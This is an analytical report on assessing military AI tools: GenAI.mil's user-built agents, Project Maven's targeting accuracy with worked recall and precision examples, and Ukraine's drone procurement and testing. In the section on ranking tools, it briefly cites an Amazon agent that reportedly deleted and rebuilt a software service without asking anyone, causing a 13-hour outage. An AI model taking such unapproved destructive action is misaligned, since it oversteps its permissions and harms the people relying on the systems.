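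### GenAI.mil and its half a million agents

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government as its first model. The platform is allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified information. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office called the platform's tools "secure for operational use" in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), a phrase that refers to data protection, not accuracy. The platform had 500,000 users within a week and a million within a month, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026).

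The department's chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, called this growth organic because people choose what to do with the tools, though they have also had plenty of encouragement to use them. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* that staff were "pressurized to use it" after the department had lost many good people. He had told one short-handed team to write a report to Congress with GenAI.mil, and the team called the result its best in five years, though he didn't mention anyone outside the team checking it.

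Agent Designer, which lets staff build agents without programming, followed on March 10, 2026. Builders can share their agents with colleagues for "immediate deployment", according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*.

By mid-April, less than five weeks later, users had built more than 103,000 agents and run them in 1.1 million sessions, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. That is an average of about 11 sessions per agent, where a session is one person using one agent once. Users were then running about 180,000 sessions a week, or fewer than two per agent. Because a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions, most of the others probably sat idle.

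A month later, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave a lower figure. He told a House subcommittee on May 14 that the platform had "deployed over 60,000 AI agents" (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). He did not define "deployed", which might cover only agents that their builders had shared or that people were still using. The figure may also have been old. Users had built 40,000 agents in the first week, so the total probably passed 60,000 in late March, and Stanley gave the same count of users, 1.2 million, that Glassman had given three weeks earlier. An old figure seems the likelier explanation, because Stanley's own office, CDAO (2026), wrote in June that personnel had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents in the platform's first six months.

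The latest figure is more than half a million agents, from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page from around November 2026 sponsored by Google, which sells the product. The total doesn't show how many agents are still in use, and it presumably leaves out those made with ChatGPT, which joined the platform along with Grok on August 31. ChatGPT came with "custom GPTs", reusable assistants with their own instructions and files, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

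Counts of users are just as unreliable. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quoted an official who said on September 22 that 1.7 million people had used the platform and about 500,000 used it almost daily. But *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same total in early July. Two days after the official spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a single week than the official had given for all time, so the 1.7 million was probably out of date.

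Training has lagged far behind use. Stanley said just over 30,000 people had been trained, about 2.5% of the users he counted. By June, 50,000 people had signed up and there was a waiting list. These totals are of little use to an assessor, who should instead ask the platform's operator which agents people in the unit have opened in the past month and who built them.

### Agents inside Maven, and drones from the unit's budget

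Users also build tools inside the Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software, where mistakes can matter more. DefenseScoop described tools that an intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division built there to combine data on its personnel, equipment and property. The battalion wanted to spare soldiers monotonous staff work, but the division must be able to deploy anywhere in the world within 18 hours, and a wrong count could send people out without equipment they need.

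In Edge Conditions' *Talking to Ourselves*, the officer who worked on CamoGPT praised another Maven agent, which searched chat messages for map coordinates and plotted them automatically. Staff had been copying the coordinates by hand from thousands of messages. The agent's mistakes could be dangerous, for example if it plotted a friendly position as an enemy one or used coordinates that a later message had corrected.

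The Army wants more such tools. According to the U.S. Army's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills*, graduates of one course should be able to build applications and agents for their units and commanders, including some that help with battle planning. At the Army's staff college, 130 students built agents for the units they were about to join (Hauck, 2026, *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*). An agent can therefore arrive with a new officer and stay in use after that officer leaves, when nobody still in the unit knows how it works.

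Small drones present a different problem for the list. American operational units have budgets for pay, operations and maintenance but not normally for buying military systems, according to CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, whereas hundreds of Ukrainian units buy their own. In July 2025 Hegseth moved partway toward the Ukrainian model by letting colonels and Navy captains buy and test small drones directly, including commercial models and 3D-printed prototypes, within the legal limits on Chinese parts. He also had the services account for small drones as consumables, like ammunition, instead of as durable property. That is sensible for something a squad may lose within a week, but it means property records will contain less about the drones, which makes purchase data more important. Even complete purchase data won't show whether someone later loaded software that lets a drone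 find its own target.

### Are commercial models good enough?

After the Pentagon awarded contracts to four AI companies in the summer of 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than those awards had. Based on public information and evaluation results, she argued that the companies' models would probably not meet the standard defense thresholds for critical military support. She also argued that safety-critical systems have always needed an independent assessment to back up the manufacturer's claims.

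Her example was Grok, which had recently praised Hitler after its developer, xAI, changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). For Khlaaf, this showed that a company or an adversary can push a model toward a particular view, which gives outsiders too much control over military systems. A version of Grok is now on GenAI.mil.

She is right that independent evidence is missing, but it is harder to tell whether the models fall short. There is no single defense threshold for a chatbot, partly because the Pentagon's AI test manual doesn't cover generative AI, and a tolerable error rate depends on the task. Newer models have also replaced the ones she was discussing. GenAI.mil received Gemini 3.1 Pro only eight weeks after Google's commercial customers did. The new model may well be better, but its arrival also supports her point about control, because a vendor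 update can change how every agent built on the model behaves.

Defenders of the platform reply that most of its uses are clerical. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), a Google executive's announcement of Agent Designer, gives examples such as meeting notes, award submissions and project checklists. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* that the users in question were average employees and not "the warfighters in Central Command". On a panel covered by TechTarget, an Air Force official said that the service had expected people to ask NIPRGPT how to make something destructive, but that they were "just trying to get time back". All three had an interest in the product's success. Still, they are probably right about most users, and it would be unreasonable to hold a tool for writing award submissions to the same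 standard as missile guidance.

They can also argue that an approved tool displaces shadow use. This was the Air Force's reason for offering NIPRGPT, and it is plausible because people with a decent chatbot at work have less reason to use one on their phones. An approved tool also logs their activity, which an assessor can then examine. But none of these officials gave figures for how far shadow use had fallen, and GenAI.mil has surely brought AI to many people who would not otherwise have used it at work.

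### How a clerical tool becomes an operational one

Defending these tools as clerical works only if troops use them only for clerical work. *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (Pharathikoune, 2025), published by the Center for Army Lessons Learned in March 2025, includes sample prompts for the two chatbots. One is a request for a route for a battalion advancing through mountains to make contact with the enemy. Another is a request to identify "high-value targets" and recommend which to prioritize. The article insists that an expert check every answer. But it also seems to reflect a misunderstanding of one of the tools it advises soldiers on, because it describes CamoGPT as a platform for optimizing maintenance and supply, when CamoGPT was mainly a way to use a language model.

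Sample prompts don't prove that anyone planned an attack this way, but the official examples for GenAI.mil have also moved toward military operations. Some of its most popular agents draft staff estimates, which set out what an operation will require. Stanley's statement to Congress cited agents that give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict" as a success. A wrong answer from one of these agents could contribute to an unlawful attack or stop soldiers from defending themselves when the law allows it. Michael expects simple uses to grow into more sophisticated ones, and the department plans to extend the models to its secret and top-secret networks.

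A tool's role can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a captain builds an agent that condenses routine daily reports into one page and shares it with the rest of the headquarters. The operations section, without modifying it, starts giving it patrol reports because it saves an hour every morning. After a few weeks the commander reads only the summary, and one day the summary omits a sentence about civilians returning to a village.

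### Ranking by the harm of a wrong answer

Each entry on the list should therefore describe a use as well as a tool. The captain's agent would have one entry for routine reports and another for patrol reports, with very different ranks. To rank an entry, an assessor can ask who reads the output, what they decide from it, and what the worst plausible result would be if it is wrong and nobody notices.

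An assessor ranking these tools should assume that nobody will notice errors in their output. Nearly every policy on the tools requires a human to check the output, so an assessor who counts this check as a safeguard will rank almost every tool as harmless. Tests of the operator and the tool together can show later whether the check works.

| Harm if nobody notices the error | Examples | First step |
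|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or an unlawful attack | Target lists; coordinates on a battle map; drone guidance; advice on the law of armed conflict | Stop relying on it for real operations until someone has tested it for this use |
| A failed or badly planned operation | Route plans; staff estimates; counts of people and equipment ready to deploy | Check recent outputs against the original data, then test |
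| Damage to a career, a contract or public money | Personnel evaluations; statements of work; financial analysis | Have someone who knows the subject review a sample |
| Wasted time | Meeting notes; checklists; travel forms | Record it and leave it alone |

An agent that can act on its own, by sending messages or changing files, should usually move up a row. Breaking Defense describes an Amazon agent that reportedly upgraded a software service by deleting it and starting over without asking anyone, causing a 13-hour outage.

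Within a row, it makes sense to start with tools that many people use or whose errors are hard to reverse. Multiplying harm by frequency to get a single score is risky, because a travel-form agent that people open 5,000 times a week could outrank a targeting agent that they open 20 times.

### How much review is feasible

Reviewing the mid-April total of 103,000 agents would take 412,000 hours if a reviewer needed four hours per agent to read its instructions and documents, try it on some cases and write up the result. That is about 200 person-years at 2,080 working hours a year. With the 45 civilian posts it had in September 2025, the operational test office would need more than four years, even if it did nothing else.

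If 1% of the agents do consequential work, meaning work in the top two rows of the table, testing those 1,030 agents at four hours each would take 4,120 hours, or about two person-years. The 1% and the four hours are both guesses. Four hours is far too little for a targeting agent. At 40 hours each, the total would be 20 person-years, which is still feasible for a department with some three million people. For half a million agents, these totals would be about five times as large.

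Somebody also has to find the 1%, and at five minutes per agent, sorting all 103,000 would take almost 8,600 hours. That is about four person-years, twice the total time needed for the four-hour reviews. It would be faster to skip agents that nobody has opened recently and to have builders answer a few questions before they share one. Some builders will understate what their agent does, to avoid the review or because they haven't thought about it, so their answers need checking.

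Reviewing a random sample of agents proves less than people tend to expect. If a share p of all agents has a serious fault, the chance that n randomly chosen agents are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if reviewers examine 300 agents and find no serious fault, they can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 1%. Among 103,000 agents, that still allows for some 1,000 faulty ones. If the reviewers recognize only half of the faults they see, the limit doubles to 2%.

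A sample of 300 would also contain only about three of the consequential agents. Even if every consequential agent were faulty and all the others were sound, the sample would contain no faulty agents about one time in 20. Reviewing every consequential agent is a better use of time.

Random sampling is more useful for checking whether builders have labeled their agents correctly. Each check takes perhaps five minutes, so one person could check 3,000 labels in 250 hours. If none of the sampled agents labeled clerical turned out to do consequential work, probably at most about 0.1% of all agents with that label, or roughly 100, would be mislabeled.

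## Measuring accuracy in the conditions of use: Project Maven

Targeting software belongs near the top of any such ranking. The Maven Smart System has one of the longest public histories of the targeting tools that troops have helped to shape. Soldiers have tried it in exercises since 2020 and used it in several wars, but few figures on how often it is wrong are public. Those figures are easy to misread because the same software can be much more accurate in one place than in another.

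### From drone video to a program of record

By 2016 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel who had just arrived at the Pentagon, proposed having software search the footage for objects. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration persuaded Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on the project. In April 2017 Work signed the memo that created Project Maven, and he put Cukor in charge.

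Work wanted AI in the field by the end of the year. Manson told Hendrix (2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*) that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause less of a stir. The first algorithms analyzed each frame of video separately, so a label would appear in one frame, vanish in the next and return. They also labeled so many things that analysts found them distracting and stopped using them. The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help them adjust the software. During a live raid, the software detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human viewers had spotted, and some of the skeptics began to change their minds.

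Google supplied some of the algorithms, and Cukor hoped it would also build what Manson calls a Google Earth for war. In 2018 its employees protested against the work, and the company decided not to renew the contract, which expired in 2019. Another firm maintained Google's algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought it and ended the arrangement. Cukor had meanwhile turned to Palantir for the map display. Palantir's prototype beat those of other organizations and became the Maven Smart System, which shows drone video, satellite images, other intelligence and the algorithms' detections in one place.

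In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises around the world, began testing the system for targeting in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. At least 21 companies took part, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a case study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The corps and the companies worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and release, timed to match the exercises. Company engineers sat with soldiers during exercises and went with them on deployments, teaching them the software and noting what frustrated them.

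After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps sent people to Europe to help locate Russian forces. By May it was frequently giving the Ukrainians "points of interest", a term that avoided the word "targets". With Maven's help, it shared 70 of these points on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to Kraus. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, took over Maven's image recognition in January 2023. NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in spring 2025. The American version had more than 20,000 users that May and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

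On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record and move to the Pentagon's AI office, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. That was almost nine years after Work's memo, and the software was already supporting strikes in Iran. The order should settle that the Pentagon's general rules for operational testing apply to Maven, but not whether the rules for weapons apply too. A user can select a detected target, compare the weapons in range and order the strike without leaving the program. Gen. Chris Donahue, a former commander of the corps, agreed with Manson that Maven is a weapons system.

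### Testing by the people who use it

A Scarlet Dragon exercise starts with simulations and ends with units firing live ammunition at practice targets. In a 2020 exercise, a rocket destroyed a tank that an AI program had located and identified. American soldiers had never done this before, according to a Bloomberg account quoted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

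The corps gave the developers goals for each cycle instead of fixed requirements. Sometimes it had several companies work on the same task, such as image recognition, so it could compare their products. The program also hired the MORSE Corporation to test and evaluate the software continuously during development. This is far more testing than most tools receive when troops adopt them, and a tester who sees every version may catch faults that a central office testing the software once would miss.

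Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed. They went to the developers, who improved it across different weather conditions. In other cases, operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Soldiers are a safeguard when they are free to do this and know the tool well enough to see when it is necessary.

Soldiers need some other way of knowing what is on the ground, though, to notice a drop in accuracy. In an exercise they have one, because the organizers placed the targets. In a war, an analyst can often recognize a false alarm by looking at the picture, but when the software misses a vehicle, no label draws anyone's attention to it. Soldiers will therefore tend to catch false alarms more often than misses, and an algorithm that labels very little may seem better than it is.

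The tests were also not fully independent. The corps was the customer, a co-developer and the test site. Some companies worked at a loss in the hope that the project would succeed, and MORSE got its work from the program it was evaluating. This doesn't show that the tests were poor, but outsiders can't check them because neither MORSE nor the Pentagon appears to have published the results. Project Maven is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and its budget is classified.

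The outside reviews don't fill this gap. The Pentagon's inspector general examined the project's contract management in 2022 and the security of its development network in 2023, not how often an algorithm mistakes a truck for a launcher. Under an agreement with CSET, the corps gave the center's researchers data and access to training events. The researchers set out to explain how the corps and its partners had built the system, and they considered the system's details unsuitable for publication. Their study is good evidence of how the testing was organized and what participants thought of it, but not of the software's accuracy.

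The exercises also left out conditions that the corps would soon meet. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson said that in early 2022 nobody had adapted the algorithms to Ukraine, snow or tanks (Bateman and Manson, 2026). An AI program had found one tank in the live-fire test more than a year earlier, but that test took place on a familiar range in North Carolina and was evidently poor preparation for finding many tanks in a Ukrainian winter.

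The team gathered more satellite images and pressed its contractors to retrain the algorithms overnight on images of the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv. It could hardly have reacted so fast without its close ties to the companies. But a model trained on tanks lined up along a road in winter may still miss a single tank under trees in July, and overnight retraining leaves little time to check for such errors.

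### What the speed figures measure

The best-known result from Scarlet Dragon is about productivity. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American cell that handled urgent targets had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in the country's military history. Probasco reports that the corps matched its performance with about 20 people. "Performance" here seems to mean speed and output, since Gen. Michael Kurilla, then the corps's commander, judged the project by how efficiently it handled targets. A cell could match the 2003 cell's speed and output and still have more wrong targets on its list. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war.

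Later figures also measure speed. In May 2025, NGA's director, Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, said that one unit had cut its targeting work from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* reports that the agency judged whether it had had a good year by how quickly its models processed images, and that the delay had fallen by 80%.

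Speed can improve accuracy. Cukor has said that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it, so software that collects the data could leave them more time to think. CSIS similarly argues that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigor, but offers no error rates to support this.

Commanders decide whether the extra time goes into checking. Army leaders hope units will be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 people made them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

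### The accuracy figures from 2017 and 2024

The earliest public accuracy figures come from a trial in the Middle East in December 2017, using video from a small ScanEagle drone. After a few days, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of buildings about 60% of the time. Just over a week into the trial, after several updates, the figure was around 80%, according to a Defense One article that Deep Blue Horizon (2017) reposted. The engineers improved the software and measured its accuracy in the same trial, so some of the gain may have come from fitting it to one drone and one area, a problem that an independent test set can expose.

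The most quoted figures come from Manson's article "AI Warfare Is Already Here" (Bloomberg Businessweek, February 28, 2024). According to the summary in Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. Another summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same 60% and 84% but for "objects" instead of tanks. It adds that the training data consisted largely of desert scenes and that the success rate fell in other surroundings. That fits Manson's account of early 2022 and would explain a drop in snow.

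Treating 60% as Maven's general accuracy is risky because users can choose among algorithms from several companies, and the system draws on many sources besides images. The version of the Maven Smart System that U.S. Central Command used in 2024 had 179 data sources. The Pentagon now also uses the system for supply and budget data, where a score for recognizing tanks is irrelevant.

Measured accuracy also depends on how detections are counted, especially in video. Suppose an algorithm detects a truck in 60% of frames, and a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. The chance of detecting the truck at least once in five frames is then 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. An engineer could honestly report either number. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so if the algorithm wrongly marks a harmless vehicle in 2% of frames, the chance of marking it at least once in five frames is almost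 10%. Misses in neighboring frames are usually related, because the same tree can hide the truck in all of them, so the real figures will be less extreme.

Judging by the 2024 figures, the software could be worse than a human, at least at recognizing tanks. People have claimed otherwise. A senior member of the Maven team, recalling an American strike on friendly forces, told Manson, "The machine can't be worse than a human."

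However, an algorithm that is worse than an analyst can still be useful. If its misses were unrelated to the analysts' misses, the two together would overlook 16% × 40% of the tanks, or about 6%, compared with 16% for the analysts alone. In practice, good camouflage hides tanks from both, so the benefit would be smaller. The stronger argument for the software is that many images are never examined by anyone. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. If analysts have time for only a tenth of the images, they will find about 8% of the tanks, while software that searches every image will find 60% but also raise far more false alarms.

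As of early December 2026, the accuracy figures from February 2024 seem to be the latest public ones, although the system's use has grown enormously since then and officials say it has improved. It probably has, because image recognition has advanced everywhere and the military has collected much more data. But Manson said in March 2026 that the public lacked concrete examples of where the algorithms are and aren't reliable. She also reported that efforts to put target recognition on drones had not succeeded. Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognize Chinese destroyers, but spray on a camera lens could make them lose track of a ship.

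Unpublished results may be better. In 2024 NGA started a pilot program to accredit image-recognition models. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) described it as an attempt to set a government standard for how robust and reliable the models are. The agency has since written formal criteria and a standard model card, and has accredited two models, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. One of the two belongs to NGA's own Maven program, so the agency was judging its own work. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reported that by May 2026 NGA was inviting companies to submit their models to a 90-day review. An assessor with the right clearance should ask for the model card and check that it describes the version now in use, rather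 than rely on a general claim of "high accuracy" like the one in NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

### Recall, and what an average hides

Recall and precision, which the Pentagon's AI test manual requires, tell an assessor most of what a single accuracy figure leaves out:

recall = targets found / (targets found + targets missed)

precision = targets found / (targets found + false alarms)

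Recall shows how many targets the software misses, and precision shows how far to trust an alert. "Identifies a tank 60% of the time" sounds like a recall figure. If it is, it does not measure how many tractors the software also called tanks.

Recall depends on conditions. Suppose a model finds 90% of vehicles in clear weather and 30% in snow, and that it snows on 30% of days. If about the same number of vehicles is present every day, overall recall is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%. A vendor could truthfully put 72% on a data sheet, but with 100 enemy vehicles in the area, the software would miss 10 on a clear day and 70 on a snowy one.

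Average recall also changes when the unit moves, even with the same software. In a place where it snows on 70% of days, overall recall would be 48%. This is the simplest form of distribution shift, in which only the mix of weather differs from the test. A test in July would have given 90%, and nobody would have had a reason to doubt that figure until winter.

When snow causes the software to miss a vehicle, every other drone in the area that uses the model will probably miss it too. If the software instead missed 28% of vehicles at random, a second pass by another drone might find many of them. In snow, a map that shows no vehicles is therefore weak evidence that a valley is empty, and an enemy might choose to move in such weather. An assessor should therefore ask for separate recall figures for each season, type of terrain and type of sensor, along with the number of examples behind each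 figure.

### Precision, and why rare targets produce false alarms

Suppose 100 missile launchers are hidden among 10,000 other vehicles. The software finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly marks only 2% of the other vehicles, so it raises 90 correct alerts and 200 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 90/290, or only 31%.

The cause is the base rate, meaning the share of all the vehicles that are launchers. Harmless vehicles outnumber launchers 100 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more alerts than the launchers do. If p is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

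precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The next table applies this formula to the same software in three places.

| Place | Launchers | Other vehicles | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training range | 100 | 100 | 90 | 2 | 98% |
| Area with heavy civilian traffic | 100 | 10,000 | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Same area after most launchers have left | 10 | 10,000 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

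The first row shows how exercises can mislead soldiers about accuracy. A training range contains many targets and few civilian vehicles that could be mistaken for them, so soldiers there learn that an alert is nearly always right. They may then trust alerts just as much in a city, where most could be wrong even though the software is working as well as before. Reports of the live-fire tests don't include how much civilian traffic was in view, but there can't have been much where units were firing rockets.

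Base rates may also help explain the mixed reports from Maven's first months. According to Kraus, more than half of its early detections were wrong, while the figure reported from the Middle East trial was about 80% correct. If the first figure measures precision and the second is closer to recall, they don't conflict, because software can find most of the people and vehicles in a video and still raise mostly false alarms. The two reports may also concern different versions of the software in different countries.

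Raising precision to 90% in the second row would require cutting false alerts from 200 to 10, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Developers can achieve some of this reduction by raising the confidence score required for an alert, but the software will then miss more launchers. For example, a stricter setting might reduce recall to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 0.2%. The software would then find 60 launchers and raise 20 false alerts, so 75% of its alerts would be real, but it would miss 40 launchers instead of 10.

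The right setting depends on the use. Someone deciding where to send a reconnaissance drone can tolerate many false alarms, since each one wastes only some flying time. Manson has heard a similar argument for tolerating more errors in a war at sea once civilian ships have had time to leave, because a weapon that misses there hits water. That argument is reasonable as long as the civilian ships have actually left and friendly ships are accounted for. In a town, the same error rate would put civilian cars on a target list.

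### When the label is right and the target is wrong

Even perfect recall and precision would show only that the software labels objects correctly. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, which tracks civilian harm (Shabibi, 2026). Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing two men and blowing off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He later told NPR that the three men were farm workers on their way home from an olive press.

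The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after NPR's reporting but never released the results. Whoever the men were, an accuracy test would count the detection as a success because the software correctly identified a vehicle. The commander needed to know who was inside and where they were going, which the software could not determine. It may still have made an attack more likely by drawing attention to the vehicle.

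Shabibi also reports that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia rose after Maven's arrival, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. This is a fair response to the claim that AI makes targeting more humane, since people who make that claim should be able to show a reduction. It is weaker evidence that Maven caused the rise, because how many strikes its algorithms aided is classified, and a campaign with more strikes would tend to kill more civilians with or without AI.

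### Measuring accuracy on a unit's own images

A unit can roughly measure the software's accuracy in its own area without the vendor's training data. It can start with its own vehicles, because it knows where they are. An analyst can collect drone images of them in clear weather, rain and snow, run the software on the images and count how many vehicles it finds. The results won't apply exactly to enemy vehicles, which look different and are probably better hidden, but finding far fewer vehicles in snow would be a reason for caution.

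False alarms are even easier to count. An hour of video of a busy road far from any enemy should produce no alerts for launchers or tanks, so any such alert is false. Dividing the number of false alerts by the number of vehicles in the video gives the false-alarm rate. With a rough guess at the number of real targets, the formula above then gives an estimate of precision.

The main pitfall is testing on too few examples. If the software finds 6 of 20 vehicles in snow, its measured recall is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. If it finds 60 of 200, the interval narrows to roughly 24% to 37%. Both intervals assume independent observations, and 20 consecutive frames of the same parked truck are closer to one observation than to 20.

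Finding the enemy vehicles that the software misses takes more work. Two analysts should search the same images separately before either sees the software's labels, because people tend to look where the labels are. The unit can then count how many of the vehicles the analysts found are missing from the software's list. Vehicles that both analysts and the software overlooked will not appear in the count, so the measured recall will probably be too high.

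## Judging a weapon by its battlefield results: Ukraine

Outsiders can't check how often Maven is right in a war. Ukraine's drones have a much fuller public record, because crews film their strikes and the state rewards them for sending in the video. Ukrainian drones hit about 820,000 targets in 2025, according to Columbia SIPA's *Speed & Scale* (2026), a study graduate students wrote for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. No test range could produce that much evidence. Units use it to choose their next drones, and the Ministry of Defence uses it to decide what to buy for everyone else. But the crews choose what goes into this record, which is an important difference from a test.

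### How a brigade gets its drones

Ukrainian units buy much of their equipment through two state websites. The Defence Procurement Agency, which buys for the defense ministry, runs DOT-Chain Defence. Brave1, a government organization that supports defense startups, runs the Brave1 Market, where units deal directly with manufacturers.

The General Staff and the ministry decide which units get access to DOT-Chain Defence and how much each may spend there. One person in the unit places the order, another receives the goods and a third signs for them. The agency then pays the manufacturer. A drone in stock should arrive within ten days, and the manufacturer has 60 days to dispatch one it still has to build, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Less corruption, more competition*.

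The two websites cover only part of what units fly, because units also have other money to spend. In 2025 CSIS counted almost 700 units that could buy directly from manufacturers, with funds from the state budget and local authorities. Columbia SIPA put the number at more than 1,500 in April 2026, and found that units still got the vast majority of their systems through their own arrangements.

Crews can also earn part of their budget in combat. Under a scheme introduced in 2025, a unit sends Brave1 video of a strike, and if Brave1's staff accept it, they award the unit ePoints to spend on equipment. A casualty earns 12 points, an immobilized tank 20 and a destroyed tank 40, according to Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*. The values change monthly with the General Staff's priorities, according to Forces News' *Inside the military marketplace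 helping Ukraine to replenish its frontline more quickly*. By April 2026, units had used ePoints to buy equipment worth 8.5 billion hryvnias (about $195 million).

Sources disagree about where units can spend ePoints. Columbia SIPA says units can spend them only on the Brave1 Market, while Ukrainska Pravda describes an ePoints account on DOT-Chain Defence. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Units participating in the Drone Line initiative will be able to order* reports that one group of drone units had received weapons under the points scheme through both websites for nearly a year. The ministry helps run the scheme, so its account is probably right.

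Published totals for DOT-Chain Defence vary widely, mainly because the website has grown so fast. It supplied weapons worth UAH 10.5 billion over six months of 2025 and UAH 22.9 billion in the first three and a half months of 2026, a total of UAH 33.4 billion by mid-April. Figures published in August show that it supplied more than 1.2 million drones and other items, worth UAH 69.2 billion, in its first year (Центр журналистских расследований, *Более миллиона дронов получили военные за год из-за DOT-Chain Defence*, 2026). By November 11 it had passed UAH 100 billion and 1.5 million items (h.ua, *DOT-Chain Defence*, 2026). Mukhina's *What do front-line units pick most* (2026) reported "over $2 billion" the same day, which is the same sum in dollars.

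The roughly $1 billion reported in TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone giant Brave1 will now let military customers order custom-built drones* is the Brave1 Market's first-year total. Adding it to the DOT-Chain total could count some purchases twice, because units logged in to the Brave1 Market can also order DOT-Chain products.

These sums show what units ordered, which is only loosely related to how well the equipment worked. Ukrainska Pravda found that units favored well-known manufacturers over lesser-known ones that were equally competitive. It also found few reviews on DOT-Chain Defence, because only procurement officers could write them. Columbia SIPA, by contrast, reports that any soldier can submit a review through a military app. The procurement agency planned to open reviews to the brigade workshops that handle faulty drones.

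### What the ministry checks before a sale

The procurement agency can buy a drone only after the ministry has codified it, that is, entered it in the ministry's supply catalogue and given it a NATO stock number. Much of codification is a check of paperwork. In peacetime, a new Ukrainian weapon goes through several stages of testing that end in state trials. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Adoption into service, authorization for operational use, and codification of new weapons* explains that in wartime the ministry can authorize a model based on the developer's own results. Its example is a rifle whose barrel must withstand 10,000 shots. Peacetime testers would fire it at different rates in heat, cold and dirt, and send it back to the developer if it failed, but in wartime the developer's test report can be enough.

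According to the ministry's *Codification of military equipment samples*, the manufacturer writes a test program, runs the tests and submits a report with evidence for each characteristic it has declared. A commission then compares the results with the declaration. The whole process takes no more than ten days if the papers are in order. The ministry codified 1,526 models of all kinds (more than six a day) in the first eight months of 2026, up from 983 in the same months of 2025, according to its *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare* (2026).

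Some drones have gone through harder tests. According to the Defence Procurement Agency's 2025 guide, *How a Drone Manufacturer Supplies Their Product to the Ukrainian Armed Forces*, a unit that likes a drone can test it with the manufacturer, and a ministry commission then runs further tests. Brave1 funds products, tests them in rear areas and assigns the promising ones to suitable units. As few as a quarter of the projects with grants reach the army. CSIS found that soldiers with combat experience had a decisive say on evaluation commissions, and that tests exposed drones to real jamming.

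Those accounts of the commissions describe the system before March 2026, when the government removed more checks. Manufacturers now approve their own technical specifications. For tactical drones, the manufacturer's quality certificate is enough for a purchase, with "no additional state oversight procedures", according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. Units that spend their own funds on the Brave1 Market can order uncodified equipment.

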